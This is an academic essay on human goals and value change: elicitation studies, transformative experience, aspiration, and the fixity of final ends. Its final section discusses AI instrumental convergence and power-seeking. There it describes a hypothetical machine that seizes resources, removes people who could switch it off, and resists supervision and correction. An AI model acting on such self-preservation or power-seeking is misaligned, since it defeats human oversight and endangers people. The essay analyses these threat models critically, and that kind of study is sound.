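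A long list can also suggest objectives that people did not have before. To check that students weren't rating everything highly, the researchers added an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and students rated it only 2.9. The students probably weren't agreeing carelessly, then, but attractive suggestions could still have given them some new objectives. Bond and colleagues also didn't try to separate ends from means. The internship list included improving one's résumé, which few people want for its own sake, so the studies don't show that people forget half of their terminal goals.

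Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, found that people listed more objectives, of similar quality, when the researchers either gave them category names or warned them that important objectives were missing and told them to do better. A list someone writes unaided is therefore an incomplete record of what they want.

### Motives that people do not report

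Other psychologists think some motives are hidden even from people who search for them. To measure these implicit motives, researchers ask people to write stories about pictures of social situations. They count themes of achievement, affiliation (close and friendly relationships) and power (having an impact on others). For comparison, they use questionnaires to ask people directly about the same motives.

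Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, combined 56 samples with a total of 6,151 people. The overall correlation between implicit and explicit measures was 0.13, so each accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for affiliation and 0.04 for power, and the power result was compatible with no relationship.

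David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger argued in 1989 that these measures reflect two separate systems. One is emotional and works outside awareness, while the other contains the values and goals that people ascribe to themselves. If they are right, a person could sincerely rank achievement first while their emotional system draws them mainly towards company. A ranking of their reported goals would then omit the emotional side of the conflict.

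The low correlation does not prove this. Questionnaires often agree poorly with other methods. Köllner and Schultheiss cite a correlation of about 0.10 between questionnaires and laboratory tasks measuring impulsivity, and they treat a figure this low as a sign that the measures are independent. But the mismatch could also arise because writing a story and filling in a questionnaire are very different activities. A few studies have found substantial positive correlations, and some researchers reject the idea that motives are generally hidden.

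### Hidden, unranked or absent

Suppose a teacher can take a job near her sister abroad or stay where she is, with her choir, and can't say which she prefers. She may have a ranking that she can't report, or she may have several ultimate goals with no ranking between them. Or she may have no ultimate goals, only a network in which each goal matters because of the others.

If a person has a hidden ranking of her goals, better questions should reveal it. Given a full list of her objectives, she should reach the same answer when she considers a choice on different days, and that answer should predict what she chooses and whether she regrets it.

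If her ultimate goals are unranked, her reasons should keep ending at family and music without settling the choice. A small bonus offers a further test. If the jobs were exactly equal to her, an extra £1,000 for the one abroad would decide the matter, so if she still has no preference, they were not equal. However, she might also hesitate because she has a ranking but is unsure what it is, so the test is convincing only if she remains undecided after plenty of time and information.

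If a person's goals have no top level, her reasons should end at different points on different days, and she should stop wanting any goal that no longer leads to something else she wants. To test this, an interviewer could ask whether she would still want to sing if it brought her no company and did nothing for her health. If she would still want to sing without any such benefit, singing is a terminal goal, and her goals do have a top level.

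The laddering studies didn't run these tests, and they asked each person only once. Other evidence makes it unlikely that people have no ultimate goals, since they take risks to satisfy their curiosity even when the answer is of no use to them. Hidden objectives are clearly part of the explanation, because people list more objectives when prompted. But prompting doesn't show how people rank these objectives, and the order may vary if, as shard theory holds, a goal's influence depends on the situation. Still, people's broad priorities stay in much the same order for years. Most plausibly, then, people have several ultimate goals, some of which they aren't thinking of at any given moment, and the goals have a rough order that leaves many hard choices unresolved.

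### A series of losing trades

A defender of the model can reply that people ought to have a complete ranking even if they don't, because someone without one can make a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Suppose the teacher has no preference between the job at home and the job abroad, whether or not the job abroad comes with the £1,000, but prefers the job abroad with the money to the same job without it.

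1. She has an offer of the job abroad with £1,000.
2. Someone offers to exchange it for the job at home. She doesn't prefer either, so she accepts.
3. Someone then offers to exchange the job at home for the job abroad without the £1,000. Again she doesn't prefer either, so she accepts.

She now has the same job she started with and is £1,000 poorer. A complete and consistent ranking would have prevented this. If she ranked the job at home below the job abroad with the money, she would refuse the first exchange. If she ranked the job at home equal or higher, she would also rank it above the job abroad without the money, and would refuse the second exchange.

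However, she can avoid the loss without a complete ranking if she never accepts something worse than an option she has already given up. She can still make the first exchange, which gives up the job abroad with £1,000, but she then refuses the second, which offers the same job without the money. This policy never makes her act against a preference, because she doesn't prefer the job she refuses to the one she keeps. The proofs that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite cover such traps more generally.

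The policy makes her choices depend on her history. Another teacher with the same preferences who had started with the job at home could accept the job abroad without the money. A critic might find this arbitrary, or say that the first teacher now acts as if she ranked the job at home higher. But she does so only after an earlier choice that her preferences didn't require. A more practical weakness is that someone who forgets what they have turned down can still lose money.

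### Whether reflection creates a top level

People might also develop a more complete ranking by thinking about their values. Richard Ngo calls one form of this *value systematization*, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. He developed the idea mainly to predict how the values of AI systems might change, but his clearest example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about maximising welfare. Someone who cares about rivers, forests and whales may similarly come to think of themselves as an environmentalist.

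Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and keeping the values one already has, which he calls conservatism. If the teacher became a utilitarian, she could, at least in principle, compare the two jobs by asking which would do more for everyone's welfare. But her sister and her choir would matter only as much as they contributed to total welfare. She may reasonably think this comparison answers a different question from the one that troubled her.

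He thinks the urge to systematise is strongest in morality and weak elsewhere, and notes that people rarely feel a need to systematise their taste in food. Even in morality, the urge may depend on education. When the psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked students at the University of Pennsylvania why a harmless but disgusting act was wrong, they readily gave justifications. Working-class adults interviewed a few blocks away were often baffled that anyone needed a reason.

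Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. Someone who starts by caring about friendship in general may come to care mainly about a few particular friends. The teacher may have joined her choir because she loved music and now care about singing with its current members. A choir abroad would then be no substitute, and she would have no broader value for deciding how much losing her own choir should count against living near her sister.

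## How people acquire new final ends

A woman might join a choir because she loves music and end up caring mainly about singing with its particular members. What she wants for its own sake has changed, probably without her deciding to change it. A defender of the fixity claim, that terminal goals do not change over time, could treat this drift as something that merely happens to an agent, like an injury. Deliberate change is harder to dismiss, because people have children, emigrate and sign up for classes in things they don't yet enjoy, often knowing beforehand that they will care about different things afterwards. The expected utility formula needs a utility function, but these people have one now and expect to have a different one later.

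### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit was among the first to describe the problem. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she thought that decision theory works only for ordinary, middle-sized decisions, just as Newtonian physics works for middle-sized objects but not for subatomic particles or on the scale of outer space. She had already proposed this in the 1980s, in *Opting*, where she wrote about large private decisions that transform the person who makes them.

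Suppose someone now rates staying at home 7 and emigrating 4. Ten years abroad would change their values, so that they would rate staying 3 and emigrating 8. If they stay, their values won't change. They should therefore stay according to their present values but emigrate according to those they would acquire abroad. They will probably be glad later of whichever choice they make.

Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, quotes Ullmann-Margalit as saying that a choice that changes a person's values "straddles two discontinuous personalities with two different rationality bases". Any advice about the choice arbitrarily favours either the old values or the new ones. Ullmann-Margalit thought a person can be irrational in making a choice only if there is also a rational way to make it. She doubted that there was one here, so she did not conclude that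 people who make these choices are irrational.

### Paul's argument about having a child

L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) made the problem widely known. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned otherwise, and personally transformative if it changes what they most care about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Transformative Experience*, falling in love can do both.

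In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) applies the idea in a six-step argument about a couple deciding whether to have their first child.

1. People usually make this decision by imagining what having a child would be like for them and comparing it with life without one.
2. To choose rationally in this way, they need at least approximate values for the outcomes. Ordinary standards of rationality allow for rough estimates and some ignorance.
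3. There are experiences that people can know only by having them.
4. Having a first child is one of these experiences.
5. People without children therefore cannot know, even roughly, what value having a child would have for them. A guess might turn out to be right, but only by luck.
6. It follows that nobody can rationally choose to have a first child because of what they think it would be like, and nobody can rationally choose to remain childless for that reason either.

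Paul supports the third step with the philosopher Frank Jackson's story about Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows every scientific fact about colour, but she learns something when she first sees red. Paul adds that until then Mary can't know whether seeing red will delight or terrify her. The philosopher David Lewis gave a more everyday example. He had never tasted Vegemite, the Australian spread, and no description could have told him what it was like.

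Paul does not object to having children or to being happy about it. Her conclusion also allows people to choose parenthood for other reasons, as they did when they needed an heir or more workers on the farm.

### How much does a person need to know?

Decision theorists have rules for choosing when the probabilities of the outcomes are unknown. A cautious diner ordering seafood in an unfamiliar restaurant can pick the dish whose worst version is least bad, and an adventurous one can pick the dish whose best version is best. Paul replies that these rules still require a value for each outcome. The diner can assign those values from having eaten good and bad seafood before, but a person who has never tasted anything like Vegemite doesn't know how good or bad it could be.

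A rough range of values would sometimes be enough to decide. Suppose a tourist is sure that tasting Vegemite is worth somewhere between −3 and 3, marmalade is worth 2, and the tourist board pays a reward worth 10 to visitors who try Vegemite. The tourist should try Vegemite, because even in the worst case it is worth 10 − 3 = 7, which is more than marmalade. Paul accepts such cases. She thinks having a child is different because the value of the experience might be high or low enough to outweigh everything else, and nobody can narrow the range beforehand.

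This is the weakest part of her argument, because people can know roughly how good or bad something is without knowing what it is like. Someone who has never broken a leg knows that it would be bad. Prospective parents similarly know that they will sleep badly for months and that most parents come to love their children. They therefore know more about having a child than Mary knows about red, though this may not be enough to settle their choice.

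### Relying on other people

In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman replies to Paul that even if a woman can't know what motherhood is like, mothers can tell her how valuable it is. People learn most of what they know about broken legs in a similar way, from those who have had one.

Paul answers that other people's experiences may differ too much from one's own. But she allows that a person could use the ordinary formula if they had a perfect physical duplicate who became a parent and reported what values to assign. The person would then have the values without knowing what parenthood is like, since Paul thinks even a duplicate probably couldn't convey that. So the real obstacle is that nobody has a duplicate, and the practical question is how closely actual parents resemble the person who is deciding.

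Survey answers are a cruder kind of testimony. Paul cites an analysis in which Ranae Evenson and Robin Simon sorted parents by income, education, marital status or sex, and found no group that reported better emotional well-being than people without children. Even parents whose children had left home did not report better well-being. Psychologists have had more mixed results, including a study in which fathers, but not mothers, were more satisfied with their lives than people without children.

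If people relied only on such averages, someone who had always longed for a child might have to remain childless. If the averages pointed the other way, someone who had always dreaded parenthood would have to have a child. Paul finds both results bizarre. She concludes that people must either ignore their own feelings about what parenthood would be like or fail to decide rationally. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, rejects this dilemma and argues that people can rationally decide whether to try to have a child. They could, for example, adjust the averages for what they know about themselves, such as how they cope with too little sleep. Paul doubts that researchers know enough yet about which traits matter.

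### When the witnesses have changed too

Testimony has a deeper problem that better surveys wouldn't solve. Paul (2019) imagines Dracula inviting you to become a vampire, which would mean giving up sunlight and mortality. In her story, your friends have already accepted and are delighted. They urge you to join them, but add that you can't understand what being a vampire is like while you are human.

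If your friends became vampires and recommended it, you might believe everything they said and still hesitate, because they would be judging a vampire's life by a vampire's values and you would be choosing as a human. Testimony from parents raises the same difficulty. Paul notes that having a child may change people's preferences so that they rate as good an outcome they would once have rated as bad, and that there is sociological evidence that this happens.

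Pettigrew discusses a similar worry about nudges, which are small changes in how officials or companies present a choice in order to influence it. One test counts a nudge as legitimate if the person approves of it afterwards. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that someone may approve only because the nudge led to an experience that changed their values.

Ignorance about an outcome is compatible with the claim that final ends are fixed. A tourist who tries Vegemite and hates it learns that eating it won't make for a pleasant breakfast, but still wants a pleasant breakfast. But if becoming a vampire changes what a person wants, complete information about the outcome would not settle the choice, because the person would also need to know whether their wants before or after the change should count.

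### A preference for new preferences

Paul suggests a solution at the end of her book. A person might prefer to acquire new preferences, which is a higher-order preference because it is about their own preferences. They could then rationally choose to have a child to discover who they would become. Someone without this higher-order preference could rationally decline.

This proposal keeps a kind of fixed end, because the wish to discover new preferences exists before the change and explains it. But Callard points out that this wish is as much a reason to emigrate as to have a child. People who want a child do not usually see emigrating as an acceptable substitute, so most of them must have a further reason that concerns children in particular.

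### Weighing past, present and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew faced one of these decisions when he spent a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he recommends thinking of oneself as a group of selves with different values, rather like a corporation. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) turns this into a rule. The person uses their present beliefs about what is likely to happen, and scores each outcome with a weighted average of the utilities their past, present and future selves assign to it.

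For example, suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child. Her past self would have given 5 to a life without children and 3 to a life with a child, and she now gives them 6 and 2. She expects that if she remained childless, she would later give her life 5. If she became a parent, she thinks there is an 80% chance that she would come to give her life 9 and a 20% chance that she would give it 4:

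Expected future score as a parent = 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8

She might give her past self a weight of 0.1, her present self 0.6 and her future self 0.3:

No child = 0.1 × 5 + 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.6

Child = 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.9

With these weights, she should remain childless. But if she gave her present self 0.3 and her future self 0.6, the result would change:

No child = 0.1 × 5 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.3

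Child = 0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.7

The rule therefore shifts much of the difficulty to choosing the weights. It also requires estimates of how her future selves would feel. Paul thinks she can't have such estimates, but testimony and surveys may supply rough ones.

Pettigrew keeps the idea that a rational person maximises expected utility but drops the idea that she has one utility function for life. Instead, she uses a weighted average of the utility functions of her past, present and future selves. This average can also change over time. If she always gives most weight to her present self, she will use a different average at 50 from the one she uses at 30, and may decide the same choice differently.

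### The student who wants to love music

Paul and Pettigrew concentrate on a moment of decision. Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people usually acquire new values gradually and by their own efforts.

Following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, Callard holds that to value something, a person must believe it is good, be emotionally sensitive to it, tend to see it as a reason to act, and feel that all of these are appropriate. For example, Callard believes that opera is valuable, but it doesn't matter much to her. Her mother values opera and would travel to Bayreuth at great expense to hear it.

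People can change themselves to serve a value they already have. Callard was a vegetarian until she visited relatives in Hungary and noticed that refusing their food made her a poor guest. She valued hospitality, so she set out to eat meat and enjoy it. She calls this self-cultivation, and the terminal-and-instrumental model describes it easily. Hospitality was the end, enjoying meat was a means, and she knew beforehand what she would gain.

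Aspiration is different because the aspirant is trying to acquire the value itself. Callard's main example is a student in a music appreciation class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls this student Jane and compares her with a classmate, Brad. Both want a good grade, but Brad would be content with that alone, while Jane would reject any shortcut that didn't also help her love music for its own sake. Jane doesn't love music yet, so she motivates herself in ways a music lover wouldn't need to. She promises herself chocolate for listening a little longer, and pictures herself walking into a concert hall as someone who appreciates what she is about to hear.

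Jane can't give an answer that satisfies her when asked why she is taking the class. If she says that music is valuable in itself, she overstates her love of music. If she says that she wants a good grade, she sounds like Brad. Callard calls Jane's reason proleptic, meaning that it is anticipatory. One side of it appeals to Jane now, such as the grade, and she will fully understand the other only once she loves music. In an interview excerpted in Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018), Callard says she wants to explain how people get themselves to care about things they do not care about yet.

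### Neither a means nor a leap

Callard has to answer a dilemma she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If Jane's new value follows from values she already has, then her ends haven't really changed, and she has only worked out what they require, as Callard did in Hungary. If the new value doesn't follow from her old ones, it seems to have come from outside or by chance, and Jane hasn't changed herself any more than someone who catches a cold has.

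Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, replies that in both halves of the dilemma the earlier self is the authority, because the test is whether the later values follow from the earlier ones. She proposes that in aspiration the later self sets the standard. Jane judges her present listening by how a music lover would listen and finds it lacking. Her efforts are therefore connected with her new value, even though that value does not follow from her old ones.

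Callard accepts that Jane's present thoughts and desires may cause everything she does. Her later self is only the standard by which those thoughts and desires succeed or fail, so Callard's view doesn't require the future to cause the past.

She also gives an everyday example of how aspiration starts. Someone living in Osaka may have a few wonderful meals and become curious about food. The meals came by chance, but they don't explain the years of tasting and study that turn this curiosity into a passion. The person also had no earlier commitment from which the passion could have followed. At each stage, the person has enough of an idea of what is good about the food to want to understand it better.

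Becoming a parent can be gradual too. According to Thomason's review of *Aspiration*, Callard thinks that people learn about parenthood for years by watching children, spending time with them and imagining having their own. A couple's decision to have a child is one step in that longer process. Paul would reply that looking after a niece is different in kind from having a child. Even so, a couple may already have some of a parent's concerns before they conceive. Paul accepts that her argument makes deep grief at infertility irrational when it comes from the thought of what having a child would have been like, though she doesn't think it blameworthy. But if a couple had already begun to care as parents do before finding that they couldn't conceive, their grief has an object that Paul's argument leaves out.

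Callard's answer to the dilemma has a gap. Jane has many possible later selves, including one who loves opera, one who loves jazz and one who has given up music for chess, and each would set a different standard. Callard assumes that the changes she discusses are improvements, which rules out a later self devoted to something worthless. That assumption may be acceptable in a theory of how people ought to change, but it leaves an account of motivation incomplete, because a person can work just as hard, and with just as vague an idea of the goal, to become someone who admires a bad leader.

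### Do ordinary reasons suffice?

Katsafanas agrees that people try to acquire new values but doubts that they need a special kind of reason to do so. He used to hate running, though he liked being outdoors, clearing his head and meeting a challenge. He made himself run until it became easier, and then noticed things he hadn't expected to enjoy, such as persisting despite the pain. Eventually he loved running itself. He had enough ordinary reasons for every run, but those reasons changed over time.

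He also thinks that Jane knows more than Callard allows. She can say that music seems valuable, that people she respects love it, and that she wants to find out why. These reasons are enough to explain why she enrolled. Few people fully understand their goals. Someone arguing with a friend may be moved by an old resentment without noticing it, yet nobody thinks that arguing requires a special kind of reason.

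Katsafanas is probably right about what gets Jane to class. But his account doesn't show that final ends are fixed, because the runner values running for itself by the end and didn't at the beginning. Callard's image of sailors who can never dock, and must repair their boat at sea with whatever is on board, fits both his account and hers. The sailors could replace every plank with one of the same shape, but they could also turn a rowing boat into a warship. Similarly, a person can have an ordinary reason for every small change and finish with ends they did not have when they started.

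### A standing desire to live well

A defender of the model can try to explain the new end by an older one. Perhaps Jane has always wanted to live well, or to be a well-rounded person, and loving music is her way of doing so. Her terminal goal would then have stayed the same.

Schmidtz gives the most careful account of how people acquire new final ends. He describes Kate, who wants to do something with her life and goes to medical school. He calls her original goal a maieutic end, which is an end that a person achieves by acquiring other ends. Kate comes to value medicine for its own sake, and it also gives her something to do with her life.

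Callard accepts that people have maieutic ends. She asks how Kate gets from wanting to do something with her life to wanting medicine in particular, and considers three answers:

- Kate picks at random from the many careers that would count as doing something. The change is then not really her work.
- Kate already has other desires that medicine would satisfy. Medicine is then a means to those, which Schmidtz wants to deny.
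- Kate gradually comes to see what is valuable about medicine. Callard accepts this answer, but it is a description of aspiration, so the general wish has not replaced it.

Agnes Callard compares an aspirant to an unfinished suit. A tailor can cut the suit to fit anyone, but it has no size yet, so it is not "one size fits all". Similarly, a first-year student who wants an education has an unfinished goal, and part of the student's work is finding out what it is. It is not a general goal that philosophy, physics and drama would all satisfy equally.

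The random answer is better than Callard suggests. Kate could toss a coin between medicine and law, go to medical school because of the result, and work hard until she loved it. She would have done that work herself, even though chance determined where she started. The objection from a standing desire has a more serious weakness once she has become a surgeon. Suppose surgery contributes 8 to Kate's living well, and she learns that a career in law would contribute 9, even after accounting for retraining. If she wanted surgery only as a way to live well, she should be glad to switch, much as someone who wants chocolate is glad to find a better shop. But a devoted surgeon might refuse, or might switch and feel that she had lost something the extra point did not replace.

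The wish to live well is also too vague to guide Kate at first. What counts as living well for her depends partly on what she cares about, which she is still trying to settle. The wish would be more definite if it meant having as many satisfied desires as possible, but then she should welcome a pill that made her adore daytime television, since she could satisfy that desire every day for the rest of her life. Most people would refuse the pill, so having as many satisfied desires as possible is probably not the end that their other ends serve.

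### How much people's values change

These arguments rely on invented or personal examples, but surveys can show how common such changes are. Responses to Schwartz's questionnaires show that most people keep their broad priorities in much the same order for years, though some events seem to shift them. In 2018 Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues reported that new mothers' priorities moved towards what Schwartz calls conservation values, which include security, conformity and tradition.

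This result is weaker evidence against fixed terminal goals than it may appear, because the questionnaires measure how important security is to a mother but not what she wants it for. A mother who rates security more highly after the birth may have always wanted the people she loves to be safe, and she now has a baby to protect, who is easily hurt. Her terminal goal might then be the same, though achieving it now takes more.

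People may also be poor judges of how much they will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and tastes. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people remembered more change than those ten years younger expected. The researchers called this the end of history illusion.

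The main criticism is that the researchers compared different people's memories and predictions instead of following the same people for a decade. People may exaggerate how different they used to be. Predictions could also fall short of remembered change even if nobody had any illusion about the future. Suppose everyone's rating of tradition has an equal chance of rising or falling by 1 over ten years. The best single prediction is no change, because that is the average of the two possibilities, yet ten years later everyone will correctly report a change of 1. For personality, the researchers could check their results against a separate study that had tested the same people twice, but they had no similar check for values.

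If people underestimate how much they will change, Pettigrew's rule becomes harder to use. The woman deciding whether to have a child may give her future self much the same scores as her present self because she can't imagine her values changing.

Many changes in values also begin with something that nobody chose. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists bereavement, war and serious illness as transformative experiences, alongside parenthood and emigration. Crockett (2026), in *Transformative Experience*, defines such experiences partly by their effect on a person's core preferences, values and goals. A soldier may come home caring about different things without having aspired to change. Such a change counts against the fixity claim as much as Jane's does, but we learn less from it about how a person could reason their way towards a new end.

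### Learning about an old end or acquiring a new one

A defender of the model can redescribe many of these changes as discoveries. A change counts as a discovery if the earlier self, knowing all the facts, would have agreed with the later one. Callard in Hungary and the tourist who tries Vegemite both pass this test. The philosopher Jean Hampton describes another such case, an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since his teens and finally left Wall Street for clown school. Callard remarks that the banker had little to learn, because he had known what he wanted all along.

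Jane is a harder case. Perhaps she always wanted pleasure and has discovered that string quartets provide it. To find out, one could offer her a pill that gives her the same pleasure in silence. If she takes the pill and sells her concert tickets, music is only a means to the pleasure she always wanted. If she keeps the tickets because she wants to hear the music, she has acquired a new end since the class.

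Having a child can give people an end that none of their earlier desires was about. A couple may have wanted someone to love, and any healthy baby would have satisfied that wish. A year later they want this particular child to flourish, and they would not exchange her for another, even one who was easier to love. They could not have wanted her to flourish before she existed, so a discovery about their earlier wish does not explain why they would refuse.

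The model has most difficulty when the earlier self knows the facts and still disagrees. Someone may be certain that they would love being a vampire and be repelled by the idea, precisely because they don't want to become a creature that would love it. Once they have changed, they may be just as unwilling to change back. There is no further fact for either self to discover. (Whether a rational agent would have to resist such a change is a separate question.)

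A defender of the model can still write down one utility function that covers the person's whole life, with one set of scores for the human years and another for the vampire years. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, discusses a related approach called the Unchanging Utility Solution. As with scores that depend on the context, such a function is informative only if the defender can fill in the later scores in advance. On the first day of class, nobody, including Jane, can fill in her later scores in much detail.

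## What human motivation implies for instrumental convergence

Nobody can predict in much detail what a first-year music student will want for its own sake in ten years, but it is easier to predict that she will want money, good health and some free time, because these help with almost anything she might come to care about. Bostrom makes the same kind of prediction about machines. His instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations. He lists survival, unchanged final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Later writers often treat most of these as forms of power.

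An agent with a harmless goal could still pursue it by dangerous means. Suppose a machine's only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. More computers would produce more digits, and people might switch the machine off, so it would often have a reason to take resources and remove anyone who could stop it. It might cooperate with people for years because that was the best way to get more digits. According to the dependence claim, it would stop cooperating if it came to expect that it could produce more digits without them.

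### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs three separate claims:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

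Thorstad has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue some money and power, for instance by working for a salary. Far fewer pursue them in ways that greatly harm others, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail and partly because most find the prospect unappealing.

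The expected utility formula can represent this example. Suppose the money would be worth 8 to someone and the harm to other people counts as −20. Robbing the bank scores 8 − 20 = −12, so the person stays at home, which scores 0. If they cared only about what the money could buy, the robbery would score 8. The terminal-and-instrumental model is therefore compatible with human restraint, and the mistake lies in inferring that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful.

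But having several ends doesn't guarantee restraint. A machine that wanted both to compute digits of pi and to make paperclips would have no reason to spare anyone. People refrain from robbery because it would damage other things they value as ends. Thorstad's example therefore supports optimism about machines only if they also care about such things.

The time and risk involved in acquiring resources can restrain an agent even if morality does not. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and he might well fail. Bostrom accepts that such obstacles matter but expects them to shrink as technology improves. A machine that could build self-copying space probes could gather resources from a large part of the universe after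 a single launch. Even a machine that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources to keep checking its count, if it had no better use for them.

Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that a machine's costs are low is assuming something about its desires. This is a good answer for costs such as lost time, but it is less convincing for the risk of failure, which depends mainly on what the machine can do.

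### How much power people want

Bostrom notes that people usually seek far more resources than they need to live, often for comfort or for social reasons such as status and friendship. In 2016 the psychologist Joris Lammers and colleagues reported nine studies of why people want power. They found that people wanted it mainly for autonomy, meaning freedom from other people's influence, and much less for influence over others. Gaining autonomy reduced their desire for power, but gaining influence did not. If this is right, a fairly modest amount of power can satisfy much of the human desire for it.

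The finding would be less reassuring about a machine. An employee who wants to be free of a manager can change jobs, but a machine that wanted to be free of people's influence would have a reason to resist the people who supervise and correct it.

Human modesty may also tell us little about agents in general. Most people have never had a realistic chance of ruling the world, so the fact that they haven't tried is weak evidence about what they would do if they had one. Some of those who came closest, such as Genghis Khan and Hitler, kept conquering. But ambitious people are more likely to become rulers, so these cases show that vast power attracts some people who can get it, not that it would attract most people.

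A different reply is based on humanity's collective effect on other species. People and their livestock now far outweigh all the world's wild mammals, although hardly anyone set out to do this. Billions of people wanted food, homes and roads, and other species lost most of the land. On this view, a large population of agents could disempower another group even if each agent pursued only a moderate amount of resources, so a catastrophe might not require Thorstad's third claim to be true. The parallel is imperfect, since some people care about wildlife and have protected part of it.

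People who first want power as a means can also come to want it for itself, as Mill thought they do with money. Their original purpose then no longer limits how much power they want. This makes it more likely that some agents will pursue power to an extreme, but for a reason that Bostrom's argument doesn't mention. He predicts that agents will seek power because it serves their final goals, whatever those are.

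### Agents with random desires

Human examples aren't enough to establish what very different agents would do. Bostrom also holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. Several writers have therefore asked what an agent would do if its desires were chosen at random.

In 2021 Alex Turner, who later helped to develop shard theory, and his colleagues proved a theorem showing that most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping more options open. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or stay on and go to any one of three rooms. If nothing is known about how it ranks these four outcomes, each is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a three-quarters chance that it would rather stay on. The theorem extends this reasoning to much more complicated environments.

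Thorstad objects that, by the same reasoning, one could make the off switch more attractive by replacing it with Dreamland, a large network of rooms that the agent can never leave and where it can do nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland has 100 rooms, the chance that the agent's favourite outcome is there is 100/103, or about 97%. A defender can reply that a sensible agent would see that the rooms are all much the same. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but thinks it also undermines the original argument, because we could no longer infer much from the number of outcomes about which one the agent will prefer.

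He also doubts that imagining random desires is useful. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, or could rob, blackmail or murder her. Most people are unlikely to harm her, even though the harmful options outnumber the helpful ones, because their values were not drawn at random. An AI system's goals likewise depend on how people train it. This objection is strong against anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast, but it leaves open what goals training produces.

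Gallow accepts random desires for the sake of argument and asks how much would follow from them. He finds that an agent would be slightly biased towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose it has three options. One leads to a certain outcome, and each of the others is a coin toss between two further outcomes. Its desires for the five outcomes are independent draws from the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The expected utility of a coin toss is the average of two draws, so it tends to be less extreme:

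Standard deviation for a coin toss = √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71

Of any two options, each is equally likely to be the better one. But the certain option is more likely than either coin toss to be the best of all three, so the agent would choose it about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32% of the time. The certain option is also more likely to be the worst, for the same reason.

This bias has no simple connection with survival or resources. Gallow points out that if the agent is highly unusual and disruptive, keeping it alive may leave more to chance than ending its life. He also finds biases towards preserving desires and towards acts that allow more choices later, but no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list. He concludes that these results support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly.

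### When more power is better

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a more mixed conclusion. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of prospects (assignments of probabilities to outcomes). In the simplest case, the more powerful position offers every prospect that the weaker one does, and some others. For example, an agent that survives can usually bring about what would have happened if it had died, by doing nothing. In such cases, more power never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises it, and may raise it. If the extra power widens the range of prospects in every direction, it will raise expected utility unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes.

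Most real choices are harder to compare, because each option makes some things possible and rules others out. Tarsney shows that in such cases there may be no answer to which option gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two positions. In one, it can rule out any outcome it likes, which leaves the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, which leaves each of the others with a chance of one in six. The better position depends on what the agent wants:

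| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule out an outcome | Expected utility if it can favour an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0 and the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent only needs to avoid the one bad outcome, while the other agent needs to reach the one good outcome. Someone who knew nothing about an agent's desires couldn't predict which position it would choose.

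The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Tarsney argues that this would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless their prospects were already very good or seeking power was very costly. In a world with many strong rivals, like the one people live in, pursuing power is usually risky and may mean giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. His analysis therefore supports the reply that human restraint is partly due to a lack of opportunity, and suggests that a machine with no serious rivals might face a very different choice.

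An agent can also have power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings, but who would each agree to different ones if somebody suggested them, so each friend can get any pizza they choose. Agents have a reason to disempower others mainly when they want different things and neither side will defer to the other.

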